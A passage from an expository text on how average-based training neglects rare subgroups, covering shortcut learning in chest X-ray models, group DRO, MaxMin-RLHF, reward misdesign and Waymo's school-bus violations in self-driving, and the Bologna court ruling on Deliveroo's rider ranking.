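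Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest four causes of such gaps. A subgroup may be rare, have unreliable labels, differ only subtly from healthy cases, or lack a feature that usually accompanies the disease, such as the drain here. Several causes can act together. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the hip fractures, and only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease were labeled "abnormal". Rarity alone doesn't make a subgroup difficult. Metal hardware appeared in only 11% of the abnormal cases, but it is easy to see.

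### Gaps in newer medical models

Foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets and then adapt to particular tasks, still have this problem. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on 4,758 X-rays, half of which showed a collapsed lung. The best model had an overall AUC of 0.964. Among the smallest quarter of the collapses, which are the hardest to see, MedImageInsight found 96.7% of those with a visible chest tube, but none of the eight models did better than random guessing on those without one.

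In that test, the researchers had trained only a final layer on top of each model. When they adjusted all of each model, MedImageInsight found 72.0% of the small collapses without a tube, and Ark+, the model with the best overall AUC, found 58.6%. The models were also poor at outlining small collapses, with or without a tube, which supports the view that they had learned to recognise the tube.

The size of the gap varies between studies. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that match X-rays with written descriptions. Five did better on images with drains, and the sixth performed close to chance overall. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier on one of the six and found a small gap, with an AUC of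 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without.

This small gap is weak evidence that the model does not rely on drains. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five of the images themselves and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain". They also seem to have compared diseased images with drains only to healthy images with drains. A drain cannot help a model tell diseased from healthy images when all of them have one, so this comparison may miss a model's reliance on drains.

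Models can also fail groups that hospitals do record. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the model CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 X-rays. CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, but its rate of missed disease varied more by sex, age and race than theirs did. In a larger dataset, it was more likely to classify sick patients as healthy if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40.

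Part of such a gap can come from using the same cut-off for everyone. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) groups patients by how likely a disease seemed before the X-ray. With one cut-off for all patients, the models found 26.8% of collapsed lungs in the quarter of patients where a collapse seemed least likely and 60.1% in the quarter where it seemed most likely. With a separate cut-off for each group, set to give false alarms to 5% of its patients without the disease, the figures were 42.6% and 44.8%. A hospital could therefore close much of this gap without retraining the model, if it accepts more false alarms among patients who seem unlikely to have a collapsed lung.

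General-purpose chatbots have also been more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports a test of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 radiology cases, each presented with eight combinations of race and sex. There were ten statistically significant differences in accuracy between groups with a basic prompt, but none when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

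Checking a classifier's performance by race and sex can miss the subgroup on which it does poorly. In mammography, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that models missed more abnormalities in images with architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue. The paper found no significant association between race and missed abnormalities.

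### Why averaging favours the shortcut

In the dataset that Li and colleagues used, a chest tube was visible in 1,753 of the 2,379 images with a collapsed lung and in 266 of the 2,379 images without one. A model that reported a collapse whenever it detected a tube would classify 81% of the images correctly (1,753 with a collapse and 2,113 without) without examining the lungs at all. It would miss all 626 collapses in which no tube was visible.

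Ordinary training lowers the average loss, which weights each group by its share of the cases, as on the support line. A group's influence on training therefore depends on both its size and how poorly the model performs on it. Once the model has learned to rely on tubes, the 626 collapses without a tube account for most of its errors, so improving on them would lower the average loss. But they are only 13% of the images. Detecting another 10% of them would raise average accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and a drop of 1.5 points on the other images would cancel that gain.

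The effect is even smaller for a rarer group. The hip fracture test included 643 fractures, of which 38 were subtle. Missing a tenth of the subtle ones lowers a model's overall share of fractures found by only 0.6 percentage points.

### How worst-group training works

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group the model currently handles worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it on several datasets, including Waterbirds, which they made by pasting photographs of water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Bird and background match in 95% of the 4,795 training images, and only 56 images show a water bird on land. A model can therefore do well by using the background, much as an X-ray model can by detecting a drain.

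Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. In Waterbirds there are four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and each group has a weight. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Take an image from one of the groups and compute the model's loss on it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small positive number. The higher the loss, the more the weight rises.
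3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Change the model's parameters to lower the loss on the image, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0. If η is 1 (unrealistically large, to make the effect visible), one update for each group changes the weights to 0.31 and 0.69. A second round changes them to 0.17 and 0.83. The model now learns mainly from the second group, however small it is. When the two losses become equal, the weights stop changing. After training, the model can classify a new image without a group label.

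The results on Waterbirds depended heavily on another setting, which limits how large the model's parameters can grow.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard penalty | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, standard penalty | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty, adjusted for group size | 93.7% | 90.5% |

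With the standard penalty on large parameters, ordinary training and group DRO both classified every training image correctly. The model had enough parameters to memorise the 56 exceptions without learning what a water bird looks like. Every group's loss was then close to zero, so changing the groups' weights had little effect. Group DRO still helped somewhat on Waterbirds, but on a dataset of celebrity faces it did no better than ordinary training, with both reaching 41.1% accuracy on the worst group.

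Sagawa and colleagues therefore made the penalty, a form of regularisation that guards against overfitting, 10,000 times as strong. The model could no longer memorise all the training images, so training had to favour some groups over others. With ordinary training, the model classified only 35.7% of the worst group correctly, even on the training images, compared with 97.5% with group DRO. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

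The last row of the table includes a correction for small groups, which are the easiest to memorise. The researchers added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant they chose by testing. With C at 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 water birds on land but only about 0.03 for the largest group, so training continues to focus on the small group after its measured loss has fallen.

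### Objections to worst-group training

Group DRO usually lowers average accuracy somewhat. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, ordinary training reached 97.0% on average and 63.7% on the worst Waterbirds group, while group DRO reached 93.5% and 91.4%. A similar tradeoff looks worthwhile for X-rays if the worst group is untreated patients. It is harder to defend when the worst group gains very little, because the method allows almost any loss to the other groups as long as none becomes the new worst.

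Noisy labels are a bigger concern in medicine. If many labels in a group are wrong, the model can lower that group's loss only by memorising the mistakes. Group DRO may then keep raising the group's weight even though the model can learn little from it. Degenerative disease would be a likely example in the bone and joint data, since 40% of those cases lacked the label "abnormal". Better labels would help these patients more than a higher weight would.

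Someone also has to identify the subgroups, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to do this. Doctors can list and label the important subgroups in advance, which takes a lot of work and misses any they don't think of. They can also search the model's errors for patterns, which is how the radiologist noticed the drains. Or a program can sort the images into clusters and look for those with many errors. In the chest X-ray data, 17% of the collapsed lung cases in a cluster with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in a cluster with few. Clustering revealed little in the bone and joint data.

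*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out a difficulty with clustering. Programs usually cluster images by the model's internal description of them, but training encourages a model to leave irrelevant details, such as scanner settings, out of that description. If one of those details causes errors, the clusters may not show it. Hospital records do not always help either, since the features behind a model's failures may not be in them, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes. (For rare situations on the road, there may be no fixed group to find.)

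Perhaps the strongest objection is that a much simpler method often works almost as well. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared group DRO on four datasets with randomly discarding images until every group was as small as the smallest. For Waterbirds, that leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 images.

| Method | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, mean of four datasets |
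|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 73.5% |
| Equal-sized groups | 89.1% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 80.5% |

Training on equal-sized groups was also about seven times faster. Group DRO's higher mean comes mostly from one dataset, MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether two sentences contradict each other. Group DRO reached 78.0% there, compared with 68.9% for equal-sized groups. Equalizing group sizes corrects for a group's share of the data but not its difficulty, whereas group DRO adjusts to each group's loss.

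In Idrissi and colleagues' study, ordinary training also scored 85.5% on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 63.7% in the earlier study. They had searched more widely for good training settings, so some of group DRO's original advantage probably came from comparing it with less well-tuned ordinary training.

The researchers' most useful finding for a hospital is that group labels help in choosing between trained models. For every method, including ordinary training, they used a separate validation set with labelled groups to choose the best version of the model. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the method. A hospital that cannot label drains in 100,000 X-rays could still label them in a few thousand and use those to choose between models.

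### Unlabelled groups and users who leave

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method that needs no group labels. The engineer chooses only the smallest group size to protect, such as 20% of users. Training then minimizes the worst-case loss over many possible changes in the mix of examples. The researchers prove that this worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss of any group of the chosen size or larger, so lowering it limits how badly the model can perform on any such group.

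In practice, the method ignores every example with a loss below some threshold t and minimises the average of

(loss − t)²

over the rest. If t is 0.5, examples with losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5 count as 0, 0.04 and 1. The third example counts 25 times as much as the second, although its loss is only about twice as high. A badly served group gains influence because many of its members have high losses.

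Mislabelled examples also have high losses, and the method cannot distinguish them from examples of a minority group. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the method as unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the people it helps may not belong to the groups that need protection. It also protects very small groups less well. The range of mixtures it must allow for grows with (1/α − 1)², where α is the share of the smallest group to be protected. This term is 16 for a group of 20%, but 2,401 for a group of 2%, such as the relay callers on the support line.

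The paper also explains how a group can lose influence over time. People who get poor service often stop using a product, and their data then disappear from the next round of training. For each group,

users next month = users now × share who stay + new users

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups join a service every month. If 90% of the first group and 80% of the second stay from one month to the next, the groups settle at 1,000 and 500 users. The second group then has only a third of the weight in the average, although the same number of people from each group wanted the service. The next model will probably serve the second group worse, and more of its members will leave.

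A model that initially serves two groups about equally well may later neglect one of them. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated this with two groups of equal size. Small random differences made one group shrink slightly, ordinary training then favoured the other, and after 500 rounds the first group had almost vanished. The researchers' own method kept accuracy at about 80% for the smaller group.

Such a loss can raise the average and so look like progress. If all the relay callers gave up on model B, the support line's success rate would rise from 95.46% to 97%.

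They also tested the method on a program that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained it on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, then asked paid participants to retype tweets with its help. For the African-American English tweets, their method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would continue to use the program from 70% to 85%. The figures for the other tweets fell slightly. The researchers calculated the long-term effects from these answers and did not track whether people actually stopped using the program. The participants were also copying assigned tweets, so they may not have spoken the dialect.

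### Averaging over raters who disagree

Chatbot training averages over people as well as cases. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model learns from raters' choices between pairs of answers. Most RLHF methods assume that all raters share one underlying reward and treat disagreement as noise, according to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026).

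*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model trained this way learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the raters. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a detailed answer nine times out of ten, and the other 20% prefer a short answer equally often. The pooled preference for the detailed answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, so the reward model scores it higher, and training pushes the chatbot towards detailed answers for everyone. The minority's ratings only narrow the gap between the two scores.

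The researchers tested this with two groups of simulated raters who had different tastes.

| Majority to minority | Majority choices predicted correctly | Minority choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

With only twice as many raters in the majority, the reward model already predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss would.

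MaxMin-RLHF first sorts the raters into groups without using group labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats. In the experiments, this placed every rater correctly after four rounds. It then trains the chatbot much like group DRO. At each step, it finds the group with the lowest reward and updates the chatbot to raise that reward.

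When a single reward model was trained with ten times as many raters in the majority as in the minority, the resulting chatbot's answers beat the original model's 55.1% of the time by the majority's standards but only 45.1% by the minority's, so the minority would have been better off without the training. MaxMin-RLHF raised these win rates to 57.5% and 60.0%. A single reward model with equal numbers of raters gave 56.0% and 52.0%, so here too, balancing the raters was enough to give the minority nearly half of the gain it got from MaxMin-RLHF.

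These small experiments used 50 test prompts and fixed the number of groups at two, and GPT-4 both played the raters and judged the answers. The method also compares scores from separately trained reward models, so a score of 2 may not mean the same level of satisfaction in each group. If careless or malicious raters formed the worst-off group, training could end up trying to please them. *Position* (2026), a position paper, accepts the criticism of averaging but argues that developers should first set minimum standards that no group's preferences can override.

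*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) tests a later method that changes the weights more gently, adjusting each group's weight according to how well the model has matched that group's preferences so far. This method gave the fairest results of those compared, with little or no loss in overall performance. But the test used a small model and survey questions on which the groups may have agreed more than usual.

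*Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises the more basic objection that methods designed for diverse raters can still select one answer when several would be acceptable. An X-ray model has to give one answer, because the lung either has collapsed or has not. A chatbot often has more freedom. For example, it can ask each user whether they prefer short or detailed answers.

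## Self-driving cars and rare road situations

An engineer who knows that an X-ray model misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain can collect more images of such cases or give them more weight through worst-group training. Engineers who build self-driving cars have a harder problem, because each road situation they worry about is extremely rare, and nobody may think to list it until a car encounters it.

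### Why rare dangers are hard to learn and measure

Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that most driving data contain almost no information about danger. Studies of unbalanced image data usually deal with about 100 common examples for every rare one, while in driving data there may be a million.

At each step of training, a program uses a sample of driving to estimate how to change each parameter. Ordinary moments push the parameter in random directions, and these pushes cancel out on average but rarely exactly. Suppose every moment pushes a parameter up or down by 1. A million ordinary moments then leave a random total of about √1,000,000 = 1,000 in one direction or the other. A single dangerous moment among them contributes only 1, so the program can hardly detect its effect.

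Liu and Feng prove a more general version. If a share ρ of the data is dangerous, the variance of the estimate (the square of its typical error) is at least 1/ρ times as high when the program uses all the data as when it uses only the dangerous moments. If one moment in a million is dangerous, the variance is at least a million times as high. The proof assumes that the ordinary moments' pushes on the parameters average out to zero, and that each push is about as large as one from a dangerous moment. The second assumption fits best early in training, when the parameters are still close to random, so the effect is probably weaker later.

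Training only on dangerous moments would help, but someone has to find them first. The model needs examples of near misses, in which the car did the right thing, as well as crashes. Even in a recording of a crash, most of the drive beforehand may be irrelevant.

Rarity also makes safety slow to measure. Kalra and Paddock worked out in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it causes fewer deaths than human drivers, who had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is e^(−rn). To rule out the human rate with 95% confidence, this chance must fall to 5%:

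n = ln 20 / r = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A single death during those miles raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers. Strictly speaking, the count should start again whenever an update changes how the cars drive.

### The crash rates that reward functions allow

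Researchers who train driving programs by reinforcement learning usually write a formula that adds points for progress, comfort and other goals and subtracts points for collisions. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used such formulas and devised a test that compares a trip in which the car reaches its destination, one in which it crashes halfway, and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would rather leave the car parked than have it crash, but of the nine formulas described in enough detail to check, seven gave the crash a higher score than staying parked.

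An invented formula shows how combining progress and safety into one score can rank outcomes wrongly. A car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 3 points for a crash. A crash halfway then scores 5 − 3 = 2, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked. If the penalty is 20 points, the same crash scores −15 and correctly ranks below staying parked.

The second part of the test asks how often the car could crash before driving became no better than parking. If p is the chance of a successful trip, the two are equal when

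10p − 15(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 0.6, or three successful trips for every two crashes. Those five trips cover 40 kilometres, so the formula favours driving as long as the car crashes less than once every 20 kilometres. In this formula, the penalty in points always equals the number of kilometres per crash that it allows. Human drivers in four American cities had 4.06 crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. That is one every 400,000 kilometres or so. To demand human-level safety, the penalty would have to be about 400,000 points.

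Knox and colleagues compared the published formulas with an estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, whom they assumed to crash 37 times as often as sober drivers of the same age. None of the nine formulas demanded safer driving than that. The strictest would still favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers, and so 74,000 times as often as sober ones. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

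One defence of low crash penalties is that a program that is just starting to learn crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty would teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting with a program that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty to a realistic level as the driving improves.

These were research projects, so we can't infer from them what robotaxi companies use. The numbers are easy to correct once someone has done the calculation. The way the researchers chose them is more worrying. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the formula by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. This corrects only the faults that appear in tests, and tests will probably miss a situation that comes up once in a million miles.

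Some formulas could make rare situations worse. Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Formulas can also omit goals. A formula that counts only progress and collisions does not penalise a car for driving past a stopped school bus, as long as the car hits nobody. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these limitations affect not only reinforcement learning but also the objectives of driving software built from separate modules.

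### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the best-documented robotaxi service. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
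|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The first row amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which made up nearly half of its total.

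Waymo counts every crash in which its car was hit or hit something, regardless of fault, using reports that federal rules require. The human rates come from police records for the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

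The comparison covers almost no snow, does not adjust for the time of day, and combines many versions of the software. Waymo also considers its mileage too low for a separate comparison of deaths. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so much of the advantage may come from automatic emergency braking. Waymo's best reply is a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than people driving recent models.

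The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research body funded by insurers, also found a large safety advantage when it examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', but the sample was small. It would be hard to dismiss both sets of figures, and Waymo's cars are very probably safer than the average driver on the city streets they use.

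### Cars that drove past school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and other drivers must stop and wait. In September 2025, some of Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for a school bus.

Waymo explained the cause in the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA's) *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). One goal of the software was to stay out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. An update, widely installed by mid-September, changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. In some cases, it then calculated that a waiting car might be blocking the bus and should move. Waiting for the bus and not blocking it are both sensible goals, but the software sometimes prioritized the wrong one.

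The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed a fix that stops the goal of clearing the way from overriding the need to wait. In December it filed a formal recall of the software in 3,067 vehicles. The report lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

By late January 2026, the Austin school district had recorded 23 violations and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine, as Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. At least four of the Austin violations came after the correction, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then started moving again while a student was crossing the street.

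At least one later violation had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin, and its software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop.

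In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed their school bus safety violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo said the correction was complete. The correction therefore did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced them, because the faulty update had been in wide use for only about two months before the correction, and NHTSA had most of a year afterwards to find more cases. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

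### Why both records can be accurate

A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to a count of injury crashes, so Waymo's good average is consistent with the violations. Even if ten of the violations had each injured a child, Waymo would still have had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82%. Ten more serious-injury crashes would have made a larger difference because Waymo had only about 3, where human drivers would have had 58. Its reduction in those crashes would have fallen from 95% to about 78%.

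Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety offices, draws the conclusion most favourable to Waymo. He told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases. Both have a point, because an average is the right evidence for whether robotaxis reduce injuries overall, but a school district can't use it to determine whether they will stop for its buses.

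Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says its cars are better than human drivers around school buses too, which is possible. Peña put human violations in Austin at more than 10,000 a year before the district reduced them. If Waymo's cars commit 23 violations in half a school year, or 46 in a full one, they account for about 0.5% of that number. They are doing better than people only if they make up more than about 0.5% of the vehicles that meet a stopped bus in Austin, and that threshold is higher if human violations have since fallen. Peña mentions thousands of encounters a week nationwide but gives no figure for Austin.

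The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment and refused to cease operations", a district spokesperson told Community Impact in December 2025. Waymo's refusal is easier to understand given its record in Austin, where its cars have 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.25 for human drivers. If a pause moved a million miles a year to human drivers, these rates imply nearly three more injury crashes each year. The district could reply that it is responsible for children getting off buses, and that fewer crashes elsewhere in the city do not make up for a danger to them.

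Comparing error rates also misses a difference between human and software errors. Careless drivers make their mistakes separately, but the recalled software was in all 3,067 cars. A shared fault can appear all over a city on the same day. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, for example, Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic because the traffic lights were dark, as Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* A shared correction can also reach every car within two weeks, which no one could achieve with human drivers.

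### Simulation, scenario tests and fixed rules

Engineers can make rare dangers common in simulation. Suppose another driver runs a red light in front of the car once in 100,000 trips. Engineers can include this in every second simulated trip, 50,000 times as often as in reality, and divide the resulting crash rate by 50,000. If the car crashes in 1% of these encounters, they see one crash every 200 simulated trips and calculate a real rate of one in 10 million. Ordinary simulation would need about 10 million trips to produce one such crash.

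Near misses in simulation also provide information, so testing does not have to rely on actual crashes. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) measures how many seconds the car was from a collision at the closest moment, and estimates how often this time falls below a safe limit in normal traffic.

The calculation is accurate only if the estimate of how often the danger occurs is accurate. If drivers run red lights ten times as often as estimated, the true crash rate from this cause is ten times the calculated rate. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) write in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* that recorded traffic often contains only typical behaviour. They therefore model drivers as having limited ability to work out the best action, and use the model to estimate how often rare behaviour occurs and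 to generate new situations. Liu and Feng add that oversampling becomes much less reliable as the number of road users and other variables grows, so most such tests cover short scenes with little traffic.

Scenario tests check how the car handles a chosen set of situations. In one, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about how the software handles situations where people make mistakes. However, a set of human crashes is unlikely to include a driver who stops for a school bus and then moves off to avoid blocking it.

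A third approach adds fixed rules that the learned part of the system cannot override, such as never passing a bus whose stop arm is out. This rule would have prevented the fault behind the recall, and Waymo's correction works similarly. But the rule would not have helped on 12 January, because the system acted on the answer that the bus had no active signals. Absolute rules can also be wrong. The 2018 simulation paper gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck, and argues that "correct" driving has too many exceptions for anyone to define it fully.

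The main objection to all three approaches is that they cover only situations someone has thought of. The school buses strengthen this objection, because Waymo had thought of them but had apparently not foreseen how a new way of predicting traffic would affect an old goal. Engineers can list "stopped school bus" as a scenario and still miss the version in which the software treats a car waiting for the bus as an obstacle.

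Some methods do not need a list of rare situations. Tesla has proposed comparing what its software would have done with what the human driver did, and saving the moments when they differ. Liu and Feng mention this as a way to find rare events but note that Tesla had published no details. They also suggest using equipment on the road to make dangerous situations less common. For example, a school bus could announce by radio that its stop arm is out, so a car would not have to interpret its lights.

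A large fleet also meets rare situations more often. At two million miles a week, a once-in-a-million-miles event happens about twice a week, and a once-in-100-million-miles event happens about once a year. Waymo found the school-bus fault this way, by investigating a rise in violations on the road. But 56 days passed between the first known case and the end of the update, and children were getting on and off buses on most of those days. The pause that Austin's school district requested would have protected them at those times, even before anyone knew the cause.

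## Deliveroo's ranking of riders in Italy

A company that overlooks rare cases can break discrimination law. Deliveroo, which delivers restaurant meals, ranked its riders in Italy by how reliably they worked the shifts they had booked. A rider who missed a shift because of a strike or an illness was marked down as much as one who had overslept. In an order dated 31 December 2020, the Tribunale di Bologna (2021), a court of first instance, found this to be indirect discrimination. According to *Frank, el algoritmo consciente de Deliveroo* (Fernández Sánchez, 2021), no European court had previously questioned an algorithm for managing workers.

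Deliveroo never explained to the court how it calculated the scores, which may well have come from a simple formula rather than a trained model. The case still helps show how a court might judge a training objective, because the legal test concerns a rule's effects on people, however the company arrived at the rule.

### How riders got their shifts

Every Monday, Deliveroo opened the following week's calendar in three stages, and riders with better scores could book first.

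| Opening time | Riders admitted | Hours a rider could typically book |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | Top 15% | Up to 40 |
| 15:00 | Next 25% | 13 to 17 |
| 17:00 | Everyone else | 1 or 2 |

The hours come from Antonio Prisco, a rider who had been in all three groups and testified for the unions. Deliveroo's own witness, Martino Madelli, gave no figures but agreed that the first group had more choice.

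Two measures, reliability and participation, determined a rider's group. Reliability depended on how many booked sessions the rider had missed. A session counted as missed unless the rider logged in within 15 minutes of its start, which the app allowed only inside the delivery zone. Participation counted how often the rider was available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday, the most important hours for food deliveries.

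Riders could cancel at least 24 hours ahead without penalty. The two sides disagreed about whether later cancellations lowered a rider's score. Deliveroo told the court that they did not, but warned riders on its website that they might. Prisco said that late cancellations had cut a reliability score from 86% to 81%, enough to drop from the second group to the third. Madelli first denied any effect on reliability, then accepted that a late cancellation could occasionally lower participation. The judge concluded that it could lower at least that measure. The software never took into account why a rider cancelled.

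### The legal test in the EU and UK

Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, such as their religion. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule to everybody that hurts one group more. In a 2017 judgment, the UK Supreme Court described the ban on indirect discrimination as one way of trying to "level the playing field".

For work, the main EU text is the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000), which covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Other directives cover sex and race. The test has four steps:

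1. There is an apparently neutral "provision, criterion or practice".
2. It puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with others, or would do so.
3. The company can still defend the rule if it serves a legitimate aim.
4. The means must also be appropriate and necessary. Appropriate means that the rule helps to achieve the aim, and necessary means that a less harmful rule would not achieve it as well.

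Workers first have to present facts that suggest discrimination, which can include statistics. The burden of proof then moves to the company. Workers don't have to show that the company meant to harm anyone.

Section 19 of the UK's *Equality Act 2010* (2010) is similar, but the rule must also put the claimant at that disadvantage. It combines the last two steps by requiring the rule to be a "proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim", as the law firm DavidsonMorris' *Indirect Discrimination UK* (2026) explains. In the 2017 case, the Supreme Court also held that claimants need not explain why a rule disadvantages their group. This could help people challenge a model whose workings nobody fully understands.

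A company can fail the first two steps without recording anyone's group, just as the hospital score disadvantaged Black patients without using race.

### The court's decision

Three Bologna unions from the CGIL confederation sued Deliveroo for discrimination in December 2019. Italian law lets unions bring such a case themselves when the victims can't be identified individually, and here the victims were all riders who had joined a strike or might want to. Discrimination law also covers access to self-employed work, so the unions didn't have to argue at length about whether riders were employees. The riders' classification did matter under the ordinary law against anti-union conduct. In February 2021 a court in Florence refused to let unions sue Deliveroo under that law because of how it classified the riders, according to Purificato (2021), in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm*.

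The protected ground was belief, and Italy's highest court had ruled earlier in 2020 that this includes union membership and activity. Some scholars object that the phrase "religion or belief" covers only convictions that resemble a religion. Purificato replies that "or" does not imply resemblance, since the law also uses it in "age or sexual orientation", which are not alike.

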